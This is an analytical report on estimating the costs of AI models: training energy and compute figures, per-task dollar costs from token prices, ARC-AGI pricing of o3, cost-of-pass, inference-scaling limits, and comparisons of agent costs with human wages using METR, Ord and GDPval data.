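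The estimate for the search was also far too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021), written mostly by researchers at Google, which had run the search, reduced it by a factor of 88, to 3.2 tonnes. Strubell and her co-authors had assumed that the search tested full-size versions of the designs, but it tested small ones, which alone made their estimate 18.7 times too high. The rest of the error came from assuming less efficient chips and data centres than Google had used.

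Google stood to benefit from a lower number, but it had records that the outsiders lacked. Even a correct figure for the search would not apply to an ordinary training run, because a developer runs such a search once and can reuse the resulting design in many models.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's figure misled people in the opposite direction. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the company counted 2.788 million chip-hours and priced them at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. The report said this covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments. But when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, many commentators quoted the figure as the whole cost of creating a rival to OpenAI's models.

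OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost about 900 times as much as DeepSeek's $5.6 million, but the two numbers cover different things. A fairer comparison is with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic said cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost about four to nine times as much as DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek was still efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, it came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

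If DeepSeek's final run accounted for the same share of research spending as the final runs of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, its research computing would have cost about $25 million to $58 million, excluding salaries. At 1,050 watts per chip, the final run used about 3 GWh, which would add only 0.016 Wh to each query in the six-month example.

### Estimates of Claude's training

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing the company used to train its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish made the same point and said some had taken far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*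 (2026).

The limit includes training after pre-training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who had published his own estimates, halved his guess for how much hardware Anthropic used to train its Opus 4 models. He also pointed out that the word "most" means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

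By the conversion above, 10^26 operations use about 118 GWh on 2023 chips. This is a rough ceiling for most of the 2026 models, because newer chips use less energy per operation and the total depends on the number format. A typical chip does 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the same number of operations can take half the time. Kaplan's limit applies to the training of individual models, so it does not show how much Anthropic spends on experiments.

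Corrections like this are rare because companies seldom disclose training compute. Ritchie (2026) says in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that outside estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, and that half of the models her team tracks, including most frontier ones, have no estimate. An error in the development estimate changes the amortised part of a per-task figure by the same factor. With a 30-fold error, the 0.55 Wh in the six-month example could really be as little as 0.02 Wh or as much as 16 Wh.

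## How a dollar cost per task is calculated

Most published dollar figures come from multiplying the number of tokens a model used on a task by the API price, which is what the provider charges per million tokens. Customers can see both numbers, so the calculation doesn't require guesses about chips, batch sizes or training. The result is what a customer would pay, which can differ a lot from what the work costs the provider.

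### Tokens times price

Providers charge different prices for different kinds of token, so the full calculation is:

*cost = (fresh input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price) + tool fees*

The table shows the cost of a job the size of Hausfather's typical agent session on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its November 2026 successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at prices from Artificial Analysis. The calculation assumes both models use the same number of tokens.

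| Tokens | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 million cached input | $9.60 (at $1.00 per million) | $3.84 (at $0.40) |
| 360,000 fresh input | $3.60 (at $10) | $2.88 (at $8) |
| 40,000 output | $2.00 (at $50) | $1.60 (at $40) |
| Total | $15.20 | $8.32 |

OpenAI cut its input and output prices by 20%, but this job became 45% cheaper because the price of cached input fell by 60%. Someone who ignored the cache and priced all the input at $8 would get $81, almost ten times the correct figure.

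Cached tokens affect the cost less when questions are short. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the price of running several benchmarks. It leaves out cached tokens on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, because they were few and cheap. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost.

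Reasoning tokens are easy to miss because providers may hide them from the customer but still bill them as output. At $40 per million output tokens, a visible answer of 300 tokens costs 1.2 cents, but 10,000 hidden reasoning tokens raise the bill to 41 cents. Tools can add fees, such as a charge for each web search. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that a cost should ideally include everything spent on the task, such as the experiments an agent runs.

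Repeated runs can also distort a figure. Gundlach and colleagues had token totals that covered up to 16 runs of the same benchmark, so they divided by the number of runs to get the price of one run.

Many customers don't pay the listed price. Large ones negotiate discounts, and providers often charge less for work that can wait. With a subscription, the cost per task depends on how many tasks the subscriber runs. Someone who pays $20 a month pays $2 per task if they run ten that month and 10 cents if they run 200.

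The cost per task depends on more than the price per token, even at list prices. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model, matches GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's input and output prices are 20% of Astra's, so the rest of the saving must come from something else, such as shorter answers.

### What the provider pays

An API price has to cover chips, electricity, staff and research, unless the provider is willing to lose money. Competition keeps an open model's price close to its running cost, but a closed model has few sellers, so outsiders have to estimate its running cost from the company's accounts.

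Anthropic's accounts show how quickly price and cost can diverge. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, for Fortune, that the company had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It lost $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Its expenses rose from about 92 cents to $1.03 per dollar of revenue.

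Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to computing capacity it bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than its long-term capacity. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Those charges are unrelated to answering queries, and without them it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) puts the cost of the short-term computing at $5 billion. It also reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic was therefore paying more for some of its computing while charging many customers less, but anyone following API prices would have seen only the lower charges.

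The 58% can't be used as a cost per token, because it probably includes computing for research. Inference made up about 40% of Anthropic's computing in 2025, according to the Epoch AI estimates in the last section. If that share still held, inference would cost Anthropic about 23 cents per dollar of revenue, and a task priced at $10 would cost it about $2.30 to run. This is a rough illustration, because margins differ across Anthropic's many products.

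Idle capacity could also change the cost per task. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments could squeeze its margins if demand slows, because its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic would then spread the same bill over fewer tasks, which would raise its average cost per task. But the marginal cost of a task would be little more than its electricity, because the chips would otherwise sit idle.

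The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI, by contrast, had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. These figures show that a customer's bill is a poor guide to a company's total spending. OpenAI may not be losing money on each API request, because the loss also includes research and payments to staff in shares.

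### One o3 test at three prices

The $30,000 puzzle mentioned at the start of this report comes from a test conducted when nobody knew the model's price. In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, test an unreleased reasoning model called o3. For each puzzle, o3 produced six samples (separate attempts at an answer) in the low-compute run and 1,024 in the high-compute run.

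ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs on 100 private puzzles. The low-compute run scored 75.7% and used 33.5 million tokens, or 335,000 per puzzle. The high-compute run scored 87.5% and used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million per puzzle. Each sample used about 56,000 tokens in both runs.

The token counts have stayed the same since then, but ARC Prize has changed the price it assumes twice:

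| Date | Price per million tokens | Low-compute run, per puzzle | High-compute run, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,600 |

The original $60 is calculated from a total that Willison (2024) recorded in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. ARC Prize first reported a cost of $6,677 for the low-compute run on 400 public puzzles, which used 111 million tokens. It gave no dollar cost for the high-compute run because OpenAI had not set a price, but said the run used about 172 times as much computing.

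On March 24, 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. On December 10, it switched again, to the $80 per million that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. Dividing cost by tokens in each row of the current table shows that it missed a row:

| Run | Listed cost | Tokens | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 private puzzles, low compute | $2,680 | 33.5 million | $80 |
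| 100 private puzzles, high compute | $456,000 | 5.7 billion | $80 |
| 400 public puzzles, low compute | $66,772 | 111 million | $602 |
| 400 public puzzles, high compute | $760,000 | 9.5 billion | $80 |

The third row still uses the March price, and its total is ten times the original $6,677. At $80, the total would be $8,880, or about $22 per puzzle instead of the listed $167. Someone comparing the two public runs would conclude that the high-compute run cost 11 times as much, even though it used 86 times as many tokens.

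The factor of 86 from the token counts is half the stated factor of 172, and ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference. Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 to get a "ballpark estimate" of $1.15 million for the high-compute run on the public puzzles. Using 86 instead, which assumes the same price per token, gives about $570,000.

None of the three prices measures what OpenAI spent. The $600 figure is the least convincing because part of o1-pro's high price probably covered extra computing for each billed token. ARC Prize's count already included the tokens from every sample, so applying that price may have counted some of that computing twice. The $80 figure is better because it comes from a product based on o3, but it may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

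BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, quotes Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, acknowledging the uncertainty by calling o1-pro's price "still a proxy". Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that ARC Prize thought the "actual o3 costs" were closer to o1-pro's, and that each puzzle may have taken up to $30,000 of computation. ARC Prize had multiplied the same tokens by a different price, with no new information about how much computing o3 used. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar mistake with the lower figure when they write that OpenAI "spent about $3,000 per task", because that number is an estimated retail price.

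The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different model from the preview, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, but did not train the released version directly on them. It tuned the released version for chat, let it read images and gave it less compute per answer. The released version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. By about June, ARC Prize had a full high-effort result of 60.8% at $0.50 per puzzle. The $30,000 estimate therefore applied only to a model that was never sold.

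### When the cheaper attempt costs more

A low price per attempt is not much use if most attempts fail. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine the two in a single number:

*cost of pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that it succeeds*

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, if the attempts are independent. The cost of pass is infinite for a model that never succeeds.

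The table applies this to five models on ARC-AGI-1, using mid-2025 results from ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | $0.002 | 0% | infinite |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $0.0078 | 4.4% | $0.18 |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | $0.0099 | 16.5% | $0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | $0.37 | 40% | $0.92 |
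| o3, high effort | $0.50 | 60.8% | $0.82 |

Claude Sonnet 4 cost 27% less per attempt than o3 but 11% more per success. The two measures differ more among the lowest-priced models, where Llama 4 Maverick cost less per attempt than Grok 3 Mini but three times as much per success.

Grok 3 Mini's 6 cents in the table comes from averages over a whole benchmark, whereas Erol and colleagues define the cost of pass for a single problem. A customer therefore can't count on getting any given puzzle solved for 6 cents. If Grok 3 Mini always solves the same 16.5% of puzzles, it solves those for about a cent each and can't solve the rest at any price. Retrying helps only with puzzles the model solves on some attempts but not others.

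The customer also has to check which answers are correct. If checking each attempt costs $1, Grok 3 Mini's cost per success rises to $6.12 and o3's to $2.47. Grok 3 Mini is much cheaper per success when checking is free, but the more reliable model is usually cheaper when checking costs more than the tokens.

### Spending more to score higher

Most models do better when they can use more tokens, so a benchmark score is usually one point on a curve of score against tokens used. In the o3 test, the model solved about 12 more of the 100 private puzzles when the number of samples rose from six to 1,024. At $80 per million tokens, the extra samples cost about $453,000, or $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved. The whole high-compute run averaged $5,200 per solved puzzle, so even a correct average can be far below the cost of each additional puzzle.

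METR describes several ways to compare models when scores depend on spending. A tester can fix the budget and compare scores, or fix the score and compare budgets. These two methods can favor different models, since one model may be better with a small budget and another with a large one. A tester can also keep raising the budget until the score levels off, and report that plateau.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured such curves in 2026. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on two software benchmarks by about 25%. In AISI's own cybersecurity tests, about 8% of tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also let the strongest models complete longer tasks. The task length they could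 complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours of human work to 14.

Extra spending doesn't always help. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give AISI's detailed results for six models and compare them with the token limits that other testers usually set:

| Benchmark | Usual limit | AISI's limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
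| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

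The small gains in software don't contradict the 25% improvement, because they were measured from higher starting limits. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it amounts to fewer than two of the 12 problems AISI used. On HealthBench, the models gained almost nothing from a limit more than 600 times as high.

The scoring was also generous. Models could submit up to 999 answers per question, and AISI counted the question as solved if any of them was correct. In half the runs, it also told the model whether each answer was right. A programmer whose tests catch every mistake could get similar results, but someone who has to pick one answer without knowing which is right would usually do worse. McFadyen and colleagues found lower scores on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or last answer.

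### Why running to the plateau overstates the cost

A high spending limit helps testers find the most a model can do, but it is a bad way to measure what the model's successes cost, because attempts at tasks it will never solve keep adding to the bill. METR's tests of the length of tasks models can complete also use limits high enough for performance to plateau, which matters when people compare the cost of those tests with wages.

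In an invented example, an agent tries 100 tasks at $1 per million tokens, working on each until it succeeds or reaches its limit. It solves 5 tasks after an average of 0.8 million tokens, another 35 after an average of 3 million, and 10 more after an average of 20 million. It can't solve the other 50.

| Token limit per task | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | $99 | $20 |
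| 5 million | 40 | $409 | $10 |
| 50 million | 50 | $2,809 | $56 |

With the highest limit, 89% of the money goes on tasks the agent never solves. The first 40 successes cost less than $3 each on average, so $56 greatly overstates the cost of a typical solved task. A company that can't tell in advance which tasks are hopeless would still pay for failures, but it could set the limit at 5 million and pay $10 per success.

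AISI found the same pattern in real tests with Irregular, a security company. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the cost per success fell as the token limit increased, then rose once extra tokens mostly prolonged failed runs. AISI and Irregular recommend calculating this cost at several limits to find the lowest point.

AISI's bills were also much smaller than o3's. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A run that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost less than $1.20 per million, while ARC Prize assumed $80 per million for the 57 million tokens o3 used on each puzzle. Many of AISI's runs probably stopped early, and an agent's tokens are mostly re-read input, while o3's were mostly newly written. A task described as using "tens of millions of tokens" can therefore cost a few dollars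 or a few thousand.

### Cheaper for the same score, dearer for the best

Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. People cite falling prices to argue that AI will soon be affordable for any task, and rising bills to argue that it won't.

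The price of inference can fall while the cost of the best result rises, because better scores often require many more tokens or a larger model. If the price falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

The price of reaching a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate rests on 13 data points and is also consistent with no fall. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that token prices for a given performance fell between 10- and 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower partly because they count the whole price of a test, and newer models often write more tokens.

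A price can fall because profit margins shrink, even if the cost doesn't fall. On the mathematics problems, the price fell 11.7-fold a year across all models but only 4.7-fold among open ones. Gundlach and colleagues use this difference as a rough measure of how much profit margins shrank at companies with closed models. After also allowing for cheaper chips, they estimate that better algorithms and model designs cut the cost about threefold a year.

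The rise in the price of the best result is less certain, because only five to seven models per benchmark set a new record. It still affects how benchmark progress should be interpreted. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price constant, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved about half as fast, so roughly half the apparent progress accompanied higher spending. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was not worth its price for many tasks.

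The ARC-AGI results show an extreme case of falling prices. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, and the model can run at several effort levels. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives a cost per puzzle for most of those levels.

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% at $0.67 | 62.2% at $1.68 |
| Medium | 91.5% at $0.91 | 71.7% at $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% at $1.04 | 72.1% at $2.74 |
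| Maximum | 92.5% at $2.33 | incomplete |

At low effort, Opus 4.8 slightly beat the 87.5% that o3 reached in its high-compute run. The price of that score fell about 5,000-fold if o3's tokens cost $60 per million, 7,000-fold at $80, or 51,000-fold at $600. None of these figures is a good guide to how fast AI prices fall in general, because o3 took 1,024 samples per puzzle, which was an unusually expensive way to get that score.

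By November 2026, the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. With scores that close, cost is the more useful comparison. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, a better score can cost less. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95% when run with OpenAI's own context-management software, and that run cost 28% less than its lower-scoring standard run, according to totals from R&D World.

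ARC Prize publishes more than one kind of cost. The competition winner's $0.20 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2 is the cost of computing, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), while the figures for Opus 4.8 are based on Anthropic's prices. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also has a footnote about provisional costs that apply Gemini 3 Pro's prices to an unreleased model, much as ARC Prize once applied o1-pro's prices to o3.

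## Comparing AI costs with human wages

A $10 agent run looks cheap next to an engineer who earns $150 an hour. People often express this as a cost ratio, the cost of a model's work on a task divided by the cost of a human's work on the same task. Forecasters use it to judge whether companies could afford the automation that AI makes technically possible.

### What each side has to include

A fair comparison requires the model and the person to do the same task to the same standard. The AI's cost should include failed attempts and the time people spend checking and repairing its output. Human work needs checking too, so counting review only for the AI overstates its relative cost.

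The comparison also depends on how the wage is defined. METR uses $150 an hour, which corresponds to a $300,000 salary for a junior AI researcher. An employer also pays for benefits, payroll taxes and equipment. If these add 30%, the hour costs $195. For a one-hour task with a $10 AI bill, the AI costs 6.7% as much as the human at $150 an hour and 5.1% at $195, but 33% if the alternative is a freelancer at $30.

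Familiarity with the work matters as much as pay. An engineer who knows a program might fix a bug in 20 minutes, while a newcomer at the same wage takes two hours. The AI costs the same in both cases, but the ratio of its cost to the human's is six times as high when the comparison uses the engineer who knows the program.

### METR's time horizon

Most estimates of the cost ratio for long tasks use METR's data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR tests agents on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a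 curve relating the chance of success to human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents typically finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks vary. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Paying for more attempts would help only with the mixed third.

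The professionals METR timed lacked the background knowledge of a regular employee. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says their times probably overstate how long an expert would need on the job, which makes human labour look more expensive than it is. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

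### Ord's hourly cost

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether the agents with the longest horizons were becoming too expensive to use. If horizons and costs both triple each year, the cost ratio stays the same. If costs grow faster, the newest agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable. Ord therefore calculates an hourly cost:

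*hourly cost = spending needed to reach the model's time horizon ÷ length of that horizon*

The hours in this formula are human working hours. An agent that needs $20 to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

Ord used a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against the money spent per task. METR's total spending was unsuitable because METR runs agents well past the point where their results stop improving. He marked two points on each curve. The first, which he calls the sweet spot, is where the hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and beyond it by less. The second is the saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a threshold he acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary.

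| | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost elsewhere on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | not given |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its final plateau starts |
| GPT-5 | not given | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human engineer | $120 | about the same at any length |

Multiplying these rates by task length gives the cost per task. GPT-5 would cost about $10 for a 45-minute horizon but $240 for a two-hour one, which is 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. At its full horizon, o3 would cost $525 for work that an engineer does for $180, and it would fail half the time.

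Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest points and at saturation. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable growth in spending. He concludes that practical use of agents will fall further behind the trend over time. A forecaster who accepts this should use METR's trend to estimate when agents will be able to do a task, then add a growing delay to estimate when using them for it will be affordable.

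Ord listed several weaknesses in his evidence. The chart covers few models, and some didn't submit their answers until the last moment, which distorts their curves. He didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line, so his claim about growth over time rests on a pattern across a handful of models. He was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models looked so expensive, and suspected that METR had estimated their costs from the prices of an older model, o1. He warned readers not to rely heavily on the finding that these models cost as much as people.

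Even if Ord's figures were right, the delay might be short. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that his analysis misses how quickly the price of a given capability falls, because he considered only models that were state of the art when they came out. The last section put that fall at about 5- to 10-fold a year on several benchmarks. At that rate, the cost of a $350-an-hour agent would fall to that of a $120-an-hour engineer in six to eight months. That delay still matters for a forecast, because if horizons double every three months, the best agents would by then handle tasks about four to six times as long.

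### Successful runs at about 3% of the wage

In 2026, a critic of Ord used METR's public records of individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. For each model, the critic took the successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% horizon, estimated their cost from token counts, and divided by the human cost of the same tasks. The median ratio for current frontier models was roughly 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew. Among successful runs, longer tasks didn't have higher ratios than shorter ones either.

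By this account, the bills are rising because agents now do longer tasks. A company that moves an agent from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks should expect to pay more, just as it would for a person. Agents become less affordable relative to people only if their cost grows faster than the cost of human labor for the same tasks. Ord uses the same test, so the disagreement is about the data and the arithmetic.

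The critic also calculated the length of the longest task each model could complete at least half the time while spending no more than a set share of the human cost. Tightening the limit from a quarter to a thirty-second of that cost ruled out some models, but the maximum task length still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months.

The critic mainly objects that Ord divides a budget for long tasks by a shorter horizon, in effect dividing the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. A model's 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to all its results, so successes on very long tasks raise it. To reach the horizon Ord uses, the spending limit must be high enough to pay for those successes, even though shorter tasks cost much less.

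GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method, the model reaches a horizon in that range only with a limit of more than $10 per task. A typical run also costs less than the limit, because an agent that finishes early leaves most of it unspent. The critic found that, across models, Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs.

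Much of the gap comes from the underlying data rather than from this dispute. Ord's chart implies a budget of about $240 for GPT-5 to reach a two-hour horizon, while the critic's newer data imply about $10. METR's chart had used o1's much higher prices for GPT-5, and METR has since revised its horizon estimates. When the critic applied Ord's method to the newer data, the models cost $5 to $59 an hour, all well below $120. The claim that some agents already cost about as much as engineers therefore fails even if Ord's method is sound.

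The most obvious problem with the critic's 3% is that it counts only successes, which may come from the tasks that are cheapest for AI. The critic found no upward trend when failures were included, although costs rose noticeably for o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they failed. The spending limits give a better answer. If an agent succeeds at least half the time and no attempt costs more than a thirty-second of the human's pay, each success costs at most a sixteenth of that pay, or about 6%, which is twice the critic's figure but still low.

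Token prices are another source of error. METR's data include only a total token count per run, so the critic assumed that half the tokens were input and half output, and took prices from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those prices were twice Anthropic's own. In Hausfather's logs, nearly all of an agent's tokens were cheap cached input and very few were output. If METR's counts include cached text in similar proportions, the critic has overestimated the AI's cost by a large factor. The estimates roughly matched the exact costs available for a few runs, so the error may be smaller. Either way, correcting the prices would probably make AI look cheaper.

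METR's clean tasks bias the result the other way. If an experienced employee needs only a third of the time that METR's professionals took, the 3% becomes 9%. Automatic scoring also makes checking free, which it rarely is at work.

The critic has better evidence on the price of running an agent. For well-specified software tasks, a forecaster can use METR's trend without adding a long delay for token costs. Ord's warning still applies to anyone who spends heavily for a last small gain in performance. Neither analysis includes the cost of having people check the results.

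### Adding review and rework

GDPval, a test of AI on economically valuable work by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), offers a way to include those costs. According to METR, it combines the model's success rate with the cost of running the model, having an expert review the output and having a person redo unsatisfactory work. A simple version for one attempt is:

*expected cost = model's run + expert's review + (probability of failure × cost of a human doing the task)*

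Suppose a company has 100 tasks that each take an engineer 1.5 hours at $120 an hour. An agent tries each task once. Each successful run costs $1.29, as with GPT-5 above, and each failed run reaches a $10 spending limit. An engineer reviews every result and redoes the failures from scratch.

| | Agent runs | Review | Rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers do everything | none | not counted | $18,000 | $18,000 |
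| Agent succeeds on 50%, 15-minute reviews | $565 | $3,000 | $9,000 | $12,565 |
| Agent succeeds on 50%, one-hour reviews | $565 | $12,000 | $9,000 | $21,565 |
| Agent succeeds on 80%, 15-minute reviews | $303 | $3,000 | $3,600 | $6,903 |

If half the tasks succeed and reviews are short, the agent's runs cost 3% of the engineers' pay, but the company saves only 30%. If each review takes an hour, the company loses money. Free tokens would save at most another $565, while raising the success rate from 50% to 80% would save more than $5,600.

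An agent is worth trying only if its chance of success is higher than the combined cost of a run and its review, divided by the cost of having a human do the task. In this example, the agent breaks even at a success rate of about 20% with 15-minute reviews and about 70% with one-hour reviews. Forecasts of savings on this kind of work therefore depend much more on how reliable the agent is and how easy its work is to check than on the price of tokens.

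The table also assumes that a success is as good as an engineer's work. Epoch AI tested that assumption on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch AI expects of human work. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models, including the two newer ones in its title. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six met the standard expected of an employee on any task.

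A score of 82% doesn't measure how much of an employee's time the model saves. Hong found that models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, and an employee might have to repeat much of the analysis to supply them. If a company accepted only work that met Epoch AI's standard, every attempt in the table would fail, and using the agent would increase the total cost. An employee could still save time by starting from the model's draft, but measuring that saving requires timing people with and without the draft.

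Whether a model's cost can fairly be compared with a human's pay can depend on the standard of work required. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. A company that would otherwise hire a contractor for that job could reasonably compare either model's cost with the contractor's fee, but not with the salary of an employee who does better work.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

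Some work has no clear end point. An engineer who makes a program 1% faster can then look for another 1%, so whether an agent or a human is the better choice may depend on how much the employer wants to spend. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring this with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

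METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants set 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

The human side of the comparison comes from interviews with two leading contestants, who estimated that six of their records took 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record from the code and discussions, then raised those estimates by 58% to match what the contestants had reported. The two sets of estimates together gave about 16 hours per 1%, which METR priced at $150 an hour and rounded to $2,500. This figure excludes research that contestants borrowed from others.

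METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the 78th record. Each run could last up to five days and use up to 32 H100 chips. METR retested each claimed improvement because training times vary by chance. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on retesting, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300.

The highest belonged to Claude Opus 4.8. METR's results under different assumptions about human costs make it possible to work out several points on that model's curve:

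| Spent on Opus 4.8 | Speed-up | Human cost of the same speed-up | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 0.12% | $300 | 0.4 |
| $3,300 | 1.3% | $3,300 | 1 |
| $10,000 | about 1.5% | $3,750 | 2.7 |

The same agent can therefore be much cheaper than a person or nearly three times as expensive, depending on where it stops. METR explains this by comparing optimisation to picking apples, where an agent quickly picks the fruit it can reach, but running it again doesn't help it reach higher. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the code, most of them rearrangements of the same few settings. The contestants also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, but each further 1% improvement cost them about the same throughout the period METR studied.

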